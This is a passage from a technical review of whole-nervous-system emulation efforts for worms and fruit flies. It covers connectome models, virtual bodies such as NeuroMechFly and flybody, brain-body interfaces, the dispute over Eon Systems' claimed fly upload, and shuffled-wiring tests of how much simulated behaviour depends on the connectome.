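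One stretch of the axon receives signals from the motor neurons that bend the head towards the belly, and its calcium rises with those bends. Another stretch does the same for bends towards the back. Information about smell enters at a third place and spreads along the whole axon, so calcium rises throughout when an attractive smell disappears and falls when it returns. The two kinds of signal add up where they overlap. Ouellette, Desrochers and colleagues (2018), in *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested whether worms need this arrangement.

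They first held each worm by its middle in a tiny channel, with plain liquid flowing past one side of its head and liquid with an attractive smell flowing past the other. Normal worms kept their heads bent towards the smell and followed it when the researchers swapped the streams after a minute. Worms showed no preference when a toxin in RIA blocked its output or a drug removed its head-position signal. However, earlier work had shown that worms without RIA can still find their way to a smell by other means.

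In a second experiment, the researchers removed the smell at set times while the worms moved their heads freely. A worm whose head was bent at that moment quickly pulled it back the other way, while a worm with a straight head did nothing unusual. RIA's response to the smell was also large when the head was bent and small or absent when it was straight. This difference persisted in mutants without the head-position signal, so another pathway must produce it, but the team couldn't identify that pathway. They also couldn't explain the speed of the withdrawal, which probably requires RIA to excite muscles on one side as well as inhibit them on the other.

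A table of synapse counts lists RIA as two entries and omits where along the axon each synapse sits, which the calculation depends on. The original micrographs show these positions, but a model with point neurons leaves them out. Such a model could satisfy the five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" and still be unable to steer this way. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that nobody knows whether other worm neurons work like RIA, so it is unclear how much this matters for the rest of the worm.

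### Switching on one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the wiring diagram more directly. They bred worms in which optogenetics and calcium imaging work in every neuron. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of light at one neuron and recorded which others responded. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head and a quarter of those in the whole animal.

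Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs (6%) counted as functionally connected, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Pairs joined by a direct synapse were more likely to pass, but many of them consistently showed little or no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others they were barely connected to.

A neuron may fail to respond because signals reaching it by different routes cancel out. To account for this, the team built a model from the connectome that followed signals along every route, using gene expression to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and activated the model's neurons one by one. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Across all pairs, however, the model's $R^2$ was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been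 more accurate.

The researchers then had a computer fit the strengths and signs of the wired connections to the measurements, without adding any connections. The match improved but stayed poor. If the unknown strengths and signs had been the only problem, it should have improved much more, though the fit also relied on simplifying assumptions about the neurons.

Part of the remaining gap comes from neuropeptides and other chemicals that neurons release outside synapses. These diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can barely release these chemicals. Fewer pairs of neurons were functionally connected, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring.

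The neuron RID is a clear example. In normal worms, activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to. The shortest routes through the wiring take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and in the mutants their responses shrank or vanished. The researchers found 53 other pairs that seem to communicate only in this way, some of them in less than a second, so neuropeptides can carry fast signals as well as slow ones.

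The atlas has its own weaknesses. The worms were held still, and the added genes slowed the strain, which crawled at 0.03 millimetres a second or less when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign. Still, the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms better than the connectome model did, and that model did better than raw synapse counts. Some of the measured responses' advantage may arise because both sets of recordings measured calcium in worms that couldn't move.

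### BAAIWorm

The most detailed worm model so far, BAAIWorm, addresses several of the problems above. Zhao and colleagues published it in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the model divides each of the 302 neurons into many compartments and places synapses and electrical junctions at particular points along their branches. In principle, an RIA neuron built like this could behave differently in different parts of its axon.

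The simulated body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra and 96 muscles. The real animal has 95 muscles, but four equal rows of 24 are easier to compute. As the body swims, the program calculates thrust and drag at its surface without simulating the flow of the fluid around it. The food concentration around the worm is the input to its sensory neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration the worm senses next.

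To set the unknown values, the team adjusted connection strengths and delays step by step until the simulated neurons behaved like recorded ones. OpenWorm plans to copy this approach, which it describes as fitting the strength of each synapse to recordings of which neurons are active together. The fitted strengths can include effects that the synapses didn't cause. If two neurons are active together because of a neuropeptide, the procedure may strengthen a synapse to make up for the chemical missing from the model. The model will then match the recording, but it may be wrong about what happens when someone blocks the peptide.

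BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour, the zigzag path of a worm approaching food, and artificial changes to its synapses alter how it moves. Its makers acknowledge that its senses are simplified and that more complex behaviour will need further work. *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* describes an independent six-week attempt in 2025 to reproduce the approach to food. The team got the software running, but the worm's distance from the food consistently differed from what they expected. They suspected the calculation of the food gradient and discussed the results with one of the original authors, but published no diagnosis, so the fault may lie in their set-up rather than in the model.

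*PGOB* (He, 2026) compared BAAIWorm's default movement with recordings of 200 real worms, using measures such as speed, turning and body shape. The model was about 11 times further from the real worms than they were from one another. Some of that gap probably arises because the real worms crawled on agar while BAAIWorm swims. Even so, zigzagging towards food is a loose test, because a model can pass it while moving quite unlike a worm.

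Other recent models make different compromises. modWorm, from *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, combines the complete connectome with a body that sends signals back to the neurons, and moves forwards or backwards in response to the appropriate stimulus. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* deals only with the neurons that switch the worm between the two directions. It reviews earlier models that reproduce these seemingly random switches, some through real randomness and others through deterministic chaos. Since both approaches work, matching the behaviour doesn't show which mechanism the worm uses.

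### Missing data or the wrong map?

On the more hopeful reading of this history, nobody has yet collected the right data. According to Asterisk, the early projects came too soon. In 2011 David Dalrymple started Nemaload, a project to control and record living worm neurons with light, and wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020, but gave the project up within about two years. The calcium indicators that made whole-brain recording practical arrived between 2013 and 2015, along with faster microscopes.

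The Asterisk article proposes recording the whole nervous system in thousands of worms. An algorithm would then search for equations that fit the recordings and use them to work out the strength of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Thousands of worms is a reasonable number. Randi and colleagues activated one neuron at a time and say that future work must activate several together, because the neurons' effects may not simply add up. At their pace of 80 pulses per worm, testing every pair of head neurons once would take about 220 worms, before any repeats.

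Money would help, though it guarantees nothing: the Human Brain Project had about a billion euros and still did not simulate a human brain.

A less hopeful reading is that the wiring diagram is a poor guide to how the neurons function. The best evidence is that the model still fit poorly after Randi and colleagues adjusted every weight. The variable responses also support this reading, because if the same connection can excite on one trial and inhibit on the next, no fixed set of strengths will be right. The wiring still matters, though. Directly wired neurons were more likely to influence each other, and the connectome model predicted some of the large responses. Worms are also tiny, so a peptide doesn't have far to diffuse. Randi and colleagues think peptide signalling may be slower or weaker in larger brains, which would make the worm an unusually bad case for wiring diagrams.

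Biologists can also map much of what the connectome leaves out. OpenWorm plans to add 31,479 possible links between neurons that release a peptide and neurons with a receptor for it. Many modellers still omit these signals, as *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* does in its simulations. The evidence therefore best fits the view that the connectome is necessary but far from sufficient, and that electron microscopy cannot supply some of the missing data.

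OpenWorm's roadmap includes a fair test of this. Before adding peptides, the project aims for a correlation of at least 0.5 between its simulated responses and the measured atlas, a modest target, since it accounts for only a quarter of the variation. A model with only wired connections should match the mutant worms better than normal ones, and adding the peptides should then improve the match with normal worms. If it doesn't, the hopeful reading will be harder to defend.

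## How is a simulated fly brain connected to a simulated body?

When the sugar-sensing neurons fire in Shiu's model of a fly's brain, a motor neuron for the mouthparts responds, but the model has no mouthparts to move. To put the model in a closed loop, engineers have to add a jointed body, a physics engine to calculate how it moves, and an interface, meaning the rules or trained networks that translate between the simulated neurons and the body. Detailed bodies and fast physics engines already exist, but the interface still involves a lot of guesswork. The dispute over whether Eon Systems "uploaded" a fly in March 2026 is largely about how much of the fly's behaviour came from the interface and the body.

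### Two virtual bodies

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, released the first version of NeuroMechFly in 2022. They set an adult female fly in resin, scanned it with X-rays, divided the scanned surface into 65 segments and added joints. They filmed tethered flies walking on a floating ball and grooming, and made the model's legs repeat the movements. Earlier anatomists had described six independent joint movements in each leg, but with only these six, the model's legs strayed far from the real ones. Adding a seventh, a rotation near the top of the leg, removed much of the error. The replayed walk also predicted which feet were on the ground, matching people's labels of the videos 84% to 87% of the time.

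The 2022 model could not see or smell. *NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) added both senses. A camera in each eye produces an image of 721 points, about one for each facet of a real fly's eye, and sensors on the antennae and mouthparts detect odours. The new version also has sticky feet, which sometimes let it climb slopes steeper than vertical, whereas it slipped on a 30-degree slope without adhesion.

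Version 2 comes with a walking controller, a program that moves each joint. Each leg has an oscillator that sets its rhythm and repeats a step copied from film of a real fly. Extra rules free a leg that catches on a block or slips into a gap. A brain model has to supply only two numbers, one for each side of the body. If the left number is lower, the left legs take smaller steps and the fly turns left.

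In one demonstration, Wang-Chen and colleagues made a virtual fly follow another, using Lappalainen's network to process the images from its eyes. It could do this on flat ground, but on rough ground it needed signals from its legs to keep its head steady. This version could not yet feed or fly.

The second body, flybody, can fly. To build it, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025, *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*) took a female fly apart, dissolved the soft tissue and imaged the pieces under a microscope. The model has 67 rigid parts and 102 independent joint movements. To find the masses of the parts, the team weighed 52 flies, then removed the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn and weighed what was left each time.

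Both bodies now run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that is also widely used in robotics. MuJoCo treats the body as a set of rigid pieces linked by joints, and at each time step it solves an equation of motion:

$$M(q)\,\dot{v} + c(q,v) = \tau + J(q)^{\mathsf T} f$$

Here $q$ holds the joint angles and the position of the body, and $v$ holds their rates of change. $M$ describes how the mass is distributed, and $c$ combines gravity with the forces that arise from the body's motion. On the right, $\tau$ contains the torques at the joints, $f$ contains the forces where the body touches the ground or itself, and $J$ converts those contact forces into their effects on the joints. The engine uses these terms to calculate the accelerations, moves the body forward by a fraction of a millisecond and computes the new readings of the virtual sensors. The equation has no term for neurons, so the torques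 have to come from something else.

A fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so simulating its flight in flybody requires time steps of around 0.1 milliseconds. Simulating the air in full would take too long, so Vaxenburg and colleagues used approximate formulas for the forces on the wings and adjusted the coefficients until the model could hover. On one processor core, 10 milliseconds of flight took about 420 milliseconds to compute, and 10 milliseconds of walking took about 70.

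Artificial neural networks control flybody's movements. The team trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewarded a network when the model followed a filmed fly's path. For flight, they used 216 recordings of a larger related species, about 43 seconds in total. On 56 recordings not used in training, the median position error was a quarter of a millimetre. For walking, they used about 13,000 clips, and the model, like real flies, kept at least three feet on the ground and more at low speed.

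The trained model did not always move like a real fly, even when it followed the right path. Real flies changed their wingbeat frequency by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the model changed its frequency by at most 10. The model also adjusted its front-leg strides more in left turns than in right turns, which real flies don't do.

### Muscles

Neither of these bodies has realistic muscles. Most of flybody's joints have an actuator that receives a target angle and pushes the joint towards it. A muscle can only pull, and how hard it pulls depends on its length and speed. Vaxenburg and colleagues therefore warn against reading the actuator signals as muscle signals, since only the resulting torques are comparable.

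Özdil, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster*, built the first detailed muscle model of an adult fly's leg. They located the muscles of the front leg in X-ray scans and represented them with 15 units, each following a standard muscle formula named after the physiologist A. V. Hill. Leaving out the angle of the fibres, it reads:

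$$F = F_{\max}\left[a\,f_L(l)\,f_V(v) + f_P(l)\right]$$

The activation $a$ runs from 0 to 1. The functions $f_L$ and $f_V$ describe how the active pull changes with the muscle's length $l$ and contraction speed $v$, and $f_P$ describes the springlike resistance of a stretched muscle. The torque at the joint is the force multiplied by the muscle's leverage.

The team estimated $F_{\max}$ by multiplying each muscle's cross-section by 28 millinewtons per square millimetre. Published values for other fly muscles range from 9 in the flight muscles to 37 in the jump muscles, so 28 could be far from the true value. A computer then adjusted the uncertain values until the simulated leg reproduced filmed walking and grooming.

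The model covers only 12 of the leg's 19 muscle groups. It omits those in the tibia (the shin) because the scan captured only part of it. It also ignores contact with the ground, a serious omission for walking because the force from the ground affects how hard each muscle has to work. The model takes one activation level per muscle unit, but a real leg has about 69 motor neurons, so modelers would still have to decide how the spikes of several motor neurons combine into a pull.

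Vaxenburg and colleagues say that to extend this to the whole fly, researchers would have to find where every muscle attaches, approximate how muscles and tendons wrap around joints, and ideally record muscle activity and movement together. They think the wing hinge and neck may be too complicated to copy in full. In *The embodied brain*, a review of such models, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) add that modellers often leave actuator strength as a free parameter because it is hard to measure.

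### Translating between neurons and joints

An interface has to carry signals from the body to the brain and from the brain to the body. For sensory input, it must convert the position and perhaps the concentration of a drop of virtual sugar into a list of neurons and a firing rate for each. Biologists know which neurons detect sugar, so the list is easier to produce than the rates. The rates matter just as much, because in Shiu's model one neuron rarely makes another fire unless its spikes arrive in quick succession.

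Connecting the brain's output to the body is harder, because the nerve cord turns the descending neurons' signals into coordinated movements of six legs. If the descending neurons for turning fire 20 times a second more on the right than on the left, a map that ends at the neck doesn't show whether the fly should turn at 10 degrees a second or 100.

The simplest solution is to write the rule by hand. The programmer might set the turning speed to

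$$\omega = k\,(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{left}})$$

where $r$ is a firing rate and $k$ is whatever number makes the fly turn sensibly. Rules like this are quick to write and easy to inspect, but a convenient choice of $k$ can hide a mistake in the brain model. If the simulated neurons fire at half the proper rate, doubling $k$ makes the fly turn just as it should. The risk is real, since Muñoz Arias found that the same brain model responded about half as strongly to sugar on the BANC map as on FlyWire.

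A trained network can replace the hand-written rule. Flybody's walking network takes six numbers that specify how the body should move and rotate next, and turns them into 59 signals for the joints and sticky feet. Vaxenburg and colleagues say that it plays a role similar to the nerve cord's but isn't meant to model it exactly. A trained network produces much better movement than hand-written rules are likely to, but it can learn any solution that produces the desired movement. If someone trains it together with a connectome model, it can learn to compensate for errors in the model's neurons. The better the network can control walking by itself, the less researchers can learn about the brain model from how the body walks.

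The most faithful approach would be to simulate the nerve cord too, and have its motor neurons activate simulated muscles. The BANC and MaleCNS maps make this possible in principle. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential "game changer" for driving a virtual body, though he considers a full loop through an intact connectome a research problem. The nerve cord's neurons would need realistic properties, since the rhythm of walking may depend on them, and the simulation would have to send signals about the legs' positions and loads back to the cord.

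The hobby project from boat.horse simulates the nerve cord as well as the brain, but loses almost all the detail in the leg signals before they reach the body. It runs the entire MaleCNS map with the neuron settings from Shiu's model, and its outputs include 815 motor neurons. A fly has 69 motor neurons per leg, or around 400 for all six, but the project combines their signals into two numbers, a left speed and a right speed. These drive a small Strandbeest, a walking machine whose gait comes from linkages that turn a motor's rotation into steps.

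### One cycle of the Eon fly

Eon Systems used hand-set rules together with ready-made controllers. In its video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account from 10 March, explains that the simulated brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. If one of the fly's feet touches virtual sugar, a cycle goes like this:

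1. The contact activates sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model, at a rate that the programmers chose.
2. The brain model, which is Shiu's, runs for 15 milliseconds. A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neuron, so the signal can cross eight synapses at most before the cycle ends.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as a forward speed.
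4. Controllers turn the commands into joint movements, and MuJoCo moves NeuroMechFly's body for 15 milliseconds. The foot may now be touching more sugar or none, and the next cycle starts from there.

Virtual dust takes a different route. As it builds up, it activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which drive the descending neurons for grooming, and a controller performs the wiping movement. The main outputs are:

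| Neurons | What they control |
|---|---|
| oDN1 | forward speed |
| DNa01 and DNa02 | turning |
| antennal descending neurons, including aDN1 | grooming the antennae |
| MN9, a motor neuron | feeding |

Shiu and colleagues had already tested the brain model's responses to sugar and to touch on the antennae without a body. The virtual fly therefore adds little evidence about whether the brain model is right, but it shows that the model can run in a loop with a body and switch between several behaviours as the fly's surroundings change.

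Eon Systems compares its method to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the combustion in the engine. The engine here stands for the fly's whole nerve cord, which also sends signals back to the brain. The method is reasonable for studying how the brain chooses a direction, but for a copy of a fly, the nerve cord matters too.

The company was frank about the shortcomings:

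- Lappalainen's visual model feeds into the brain model, but the company calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Looming objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body has no escape behaviour.
- The programmers set the links between neurons and movements by hand, and these are "somewhat arbitrarily chosen".
- Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the fly can't become full.
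- The program uses only a handful of the descending neurons. In a real fly these work in groups, and some of them recruit many others.
- An exchange every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. A flying fruit fly beats its wings about three times in that period.

The account also says that the simulated fly doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. To reproduce that range, Eon expects to need additional learning, more detailed connections to the body and more recordings from living flies.

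### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

Two days before the technical account appeared, Eon's chief executive described the same system very differently in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling it "a real uploaded animal" (Andregg, 2026). He wrote that nobody knows what its experience is, that the company takes the possibility that it has experience seriously, and that it was working to give the fly a rich environment. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body.

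Andregg acknowledged that FlyWire doesn't include the motor neurons that run the body and that the virtual fly can't form long-term memories. But he also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from only the connections, their weights, their signs and a simple model neuron. He left out the walking controllers and the hand-set rules, without which the fly couldn't walk. He didn't explain the 91%, but it is probably the share of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues' model got right without a body. If so, it doesn't measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

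Critics focused on the controllers. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from about two weeks later, points out that a short script could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation, a brain-emulation charity, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with a built-in gait will turn even badly timed signals into tidy steps, so viewers can't see the brain model's mistakes. Both objections show that the video is weak evidence for the brain model, but they don't show that the model is wrong or undermine the experiments on real flies that support it.

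Andregg replied, in an interview with The Verge that the essay quotes, that uploading has different levels. A copy can indeed be more or less accurate, but *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that by that standard, Shiu's model and Lappalainen's would already have been partial uploads before Eon combined them, and so would any model that uses some real wiring.

The word also suggests that a particular animal was moved into the computer, but the brain map came from one female fly, the body from another, and the visual model's wiring from several partial reconstructions. "Emulation" also fits the whole fly poorly, because the program produces walking without any parts that do the work of a fly's nerve cord and muscles. The term fits the brain model better, but only at a very coarse level of detail.

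Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point a few weeks later. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he says that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". "Embodied model" is the better name, because Wang-Chen and Ramdya reserve "digital twin" for a model of one particular animal, continually updated with measurements of that animal, and the fly in FlyWire died years ago.

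Eon also said in March that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation or upload is, and that it would ask for comments. It is unclear whether the company has published it. Carboncopies Foundation has suggested that such a standard should compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, rather than check whether the virtual fly reaches its food. One candidate for this test is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which the activity moves around as the fly turns. A simulated fly without a working compass could still reach its food, but it would fail the test.

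Outsiders can't yet run such checks on the March fly because Eon has not published the details of how it was built. Even the method is unclear, since The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces, while Eon describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia who helped build flybody, told the magazine that without those details nobody can say whether the fly's wiring works any better than a random network would.

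## How much of the simulated fly's behaviour comes from its wiring?

To find out whether a simulated fly's behaviour depends on its wiring, researchers scramble the wiring to make a "null network" and run the simulation again. If the null network behaves as the original did, the real connections weren't responsible for the behaviour, however lifelike it looked. If it fails, the behaviour depended on some feature of the connections that the scrambling changed.

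Suppose that neuron A has 12 synapses onto neuron B, and neuron C has 5 onto neuron D. A simple shuffle swaps the targets, so that A has 12 synapses onto D and C has 5 onto B. Every neuron still sends out and receives as many connections as before, and inhibitory neurons remain inhibitory, but the routes from particular senses to particular muscles are gone. Other shuffles change less. Muñoz Arias, who ran both of the fly maps that include the nerve cord, used five:

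| Shuffle | What it preserves | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole nervous system | each connection's source, sign and synapse count | the behaviour depends on which neurons connect |
| Within a broad class, such as interneurons of the left nerve cord | also the class of each target | it needs finer organisation than classes |
| Within a cell type | also the cell type of each target | it needs particular partners within a type |
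| Within a cell type and leg segment | also the leg that the target serves | it needs particular partners within one leg's circuit |
| Synapse counts only | every connection, with the counts exchanged among a neuron's outputs | it depends on how strong each connection is |

Most of these tests compared the real network with five null networks of each kind. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth, so it would come first or last a third of the time. With $n$ null networks the chance is $2/(n+1)$, so reducing it to 5% would take 39 null networks. Muñoz Arias used at most ten of each kind, and therefore relies on results that agree across several shuffles or across both maps.

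### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Null networks matter most when a model contains a trained interface. About two weeks after Eon announced its fly, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (*The digital sphinx*, 2026) gave a virtual fly the nervous system of a worm. They simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* with graded voltages and set the connection strengths from synapse counts. They fed the angles of the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, so a bend in a leg might reach a neuron that normally detects a smell. They left the worm's neurons untrained, but used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques at the fly's legs.

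The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, so their wiring cannot have evolved to produce this gait.

It worked because the trained network needed little from the worm except a record of what the legs were doing. Call the sensor readings $s$, the activity they cause in the worm's neurons $N(s)$, and the trained network $D$. The torques are then $D(N(s))$. If some other set of neurons $N'$ carries enough of the same information, training can find a different $D'$ for which

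$$D'(N'(s)) \approx D(N(s))$$

and the fly walks just as well. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness in it for this to work. Such a match doesn't count as emulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

eLife published the preprint with three anonymous reviews. The reviewers accepted its warning but wanted better evidence. Brunton's team had written that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, and one reviewer asked them to test this and to try a shuffled connectome too. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. The third doubted that the trick would work as easily for behaviour such as visual navigation, and asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory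 connections. Comparing the model with a random or shuffled network would be one way, but the published version is unrevised and includes no such comparison. *The digital sphinx* therefore shows that a worm's connectome can produce a lifelike walk in a simulated fly, but not whether a fly's connectome would do better.

### A trained controller with a fly's connections

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the wiring has a small effect on the simulated fly's behaviour. Their controller, FlyGM, has a unit for each neuron in the FlyWire brain and passes signals only along real connections. Each unit holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. Training adjusts how the units respond, how sensor readings enter the network and how its output becomes movement. The researchers first trained FlyGM to imitate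 the walking network that came with the flybody model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The team trained a shuffled connectome, a random graph and a standard neural network in the same way. They then measured how far the virtual fly's orientation strayed from its target, in degrees:

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
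|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Connectome with all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Standard neural network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

All connections in the shuffled and random graphs had equal strength, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where the real wiring consistently beat the shuffled wiring by two to three degrees. But the model with shuffled wiring also learned to walk and turn. FlyGM also did much better than five standard graph network designs, though these held only 4 to 16 numbers per neuron because larger versions wouldn't fit in memory.

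Jin and colleagues didn't try shuffling the wiring within cell types, so it is unclear which of its features helped. The advantage may come from something as broad as keeping the two sides of the brain apart. It also doesn't show that FlyGM works like a fly. FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in Shiu's model. FlyWire also ends at the neck, so the trained output network has to replace the nerve cord.

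### Fifteen pathways, untrained

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) by training nothing. They ran the female map, BANC, with Shiu's model neuron and left all the neuron's constants unchanged. Their network has 172,433 units, more than BANC's published count, because they simulated every cell in the table of connections, including 6,404 labelled in the map as glia or other non-neuronal cells, which have hardly any synapses.

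Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew from living flies. For each one, they wrote down in advance what would count as success, then activated a group of neurons and recorded from a target. A pathway passed if the signal reached the target, largely disappeared when they shuffled the network, and had the effect they had specified from the animal's behaviour.

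Seven pathways passed. Sugar on the mouthparts activated MN9, the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. A bitter taste suppressed that response, although the team had expected this test to fail. In two separate tests, visual neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers a fast take-off. A descending neuron for grooming drove the front legs and almost nothing else. The last two passes were for steering, one for the descending neuron DNa02 and one for a group of output neurons from the central complex.

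Some of these passes are weak. MN9 stayed silent when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, an input that had produced 67 spikes a second in Shiu's model. When the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, MN9 still reached only 1.9 spikes a second. In one of Muñoz Arias's tests, the same map, constant and input gave about 20 spikes a second. The two studies used different tables of BANC's synapses, with 35.7 million and 41.8 million entries, which may explain part of the gap. The map evidently contains the route from sugar to the proboscis, but the strength of the response isn't reliable.

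The steering results have a different problem. The test required more activity in the leg motor neurons on the side of the activated neuron, but in the simulated body this lengthens the steps on that side and turns the fly the other way. In a real fly, DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, so the fly turns towards that side. The model couldn't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest and can't fire any less. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a background input of two pulses a second, DNa02 lowered the activity on its own side, though by slightly less than their threshold. But the same background input made the sugar response too weak to pass.

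Four more pathways worked only in part or with help. The giant fibre couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump muscle because the map shows only 13 synapses between them across both sides, compared with the 162 needed to activate a resting neuron. In real flies, electrical synapses also join these cells. Manually adding a connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side made the motor neuron follow every spike. The command for walking backwards reached the legs, but the model had no way to distinguish forward steps from backward ones.

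The remaining four failed, including sugar on the legs. Many of the results fit a rough rule. A pathway onto a single known neuron conducted at some level of stimulation if it supplied at least 2% of that neuron's input, and did not conduct if it supplied 0.03% or less. If the rule holds in living flies, it would help researchers tell where a wiring diagram is likely to be enough. The 2% figure depends on Shiu's constants.

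### Following a smell

Minnick and colleagues then put the network into NeuroMechFly's body. The leg motor neurons set the size of each leg's steps, while a ready-made controller supplied the stepping pattern. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour targets, most of them behind walls.

On average, a simulated fly reached 30.25 targets (95%) with the real wiring, 5.8 (18%) with shuffled wiring, and 3.45 with the mushroom body removed. A random walk reached 2.2. The researchers also recorded the leg commands of successful flies and replayed them with the senses disconnected and the starting direction rotated by 30 degrees. The replays reached 2% of the targets, compared with 94% for flies that started at the same angle and could sense their surroundings. The researchers conclude in the abstract that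 navigation "needs the measured wiring and sensory feedback".

The replays are good evidence that the fly needed its senses. The shuffled networks are much weaker evidence about the wiring, because of how the fly turned. The program measured the odour at the left and right of the head, $L$ and $R$, and shortened the steps on the side where it was stronger, multiplying them by

$$m = 1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v, \qquad |e| = \tanh(\beta^2), \qquad \beta = -500\,\frac{L-R}{\text{mean}(L,R)}$$

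with $m$ kept between 0.3 and 1. The values of $L$ and $R$ came directly from the arena. The network supplied only $v$, the "valence": the number of spikes from mushroom-body output neurons that promote approach, minus the number from those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant. If $v$ is negative, the program shortens the steps on the other side instead and the fly turns away.

The rule is very sensitive. A difference of half a percent between the two sides makes $\beta$ equal to 2.5 in size, and $|e|$ is then almost exactly 1. The real network had a valence of about 1.41, so the formula gives −0.13, which the lower limit raises to 0.3. The legs on that side take steps less than a third of their usual length, and the fly swings round towards the smell. In a shuffled network the valence was about 0.11, $m$ is 0.91, and the fly hardly turns. Both programs had the same information about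 where the smell was stronger. (A similar rule, with no valence in it, turned the fly away from walls.)

In November, Muñoz Arias rebuilt this system and changed one part at a time. The average number of targets reached, out of 32, was:

| Set-up | Real wiring | Shuffled | Mushroom body removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence from the network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
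| Odour rule switched off | 1.9 | not reported | not reported |

With the odour rule off, the real wiring did no better than a random walk, even though the network still produced its full valence. When the valence was fixed, any wiring was good enough. The rebuild isn't an exact copy, because Muñoz Arias had to guess details such as the layout of the arenas, and its score of 71% missed a preset target of coming within 15 percentage points of the original. But Minnick and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own model. In a smaller arena with three targets, flies without a mushroom body reached none of them, but reached all three when the valence was fixed at 1.44 or even 0.7. They also state in their discussion that the rule computes the turn and the network supplies the valence. This claim is much more modest than the one in the abstract, and it anticipates most of the criticism.

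Smell signals do travel through several layers of real wiring to the mushroom body's output neurons, and shuffling the wiring reduces the valence to less than a tenth of its original value. But that drop partly reflects how the valence is calculated. Of the 104 output neurons, 75 count as promoting approach, so almost any general rise in activity gives a positive valence. Its size depends on the constant, which Minnick's team set from the real network and also applied to the shuffled ones. For the male map, MaleCNS, Muñoz Arias calculated the constant separately for each network. The shuffled networks still had a valence of 1.27 and reached more targets than the real one, 23.6 compared with 19.7.

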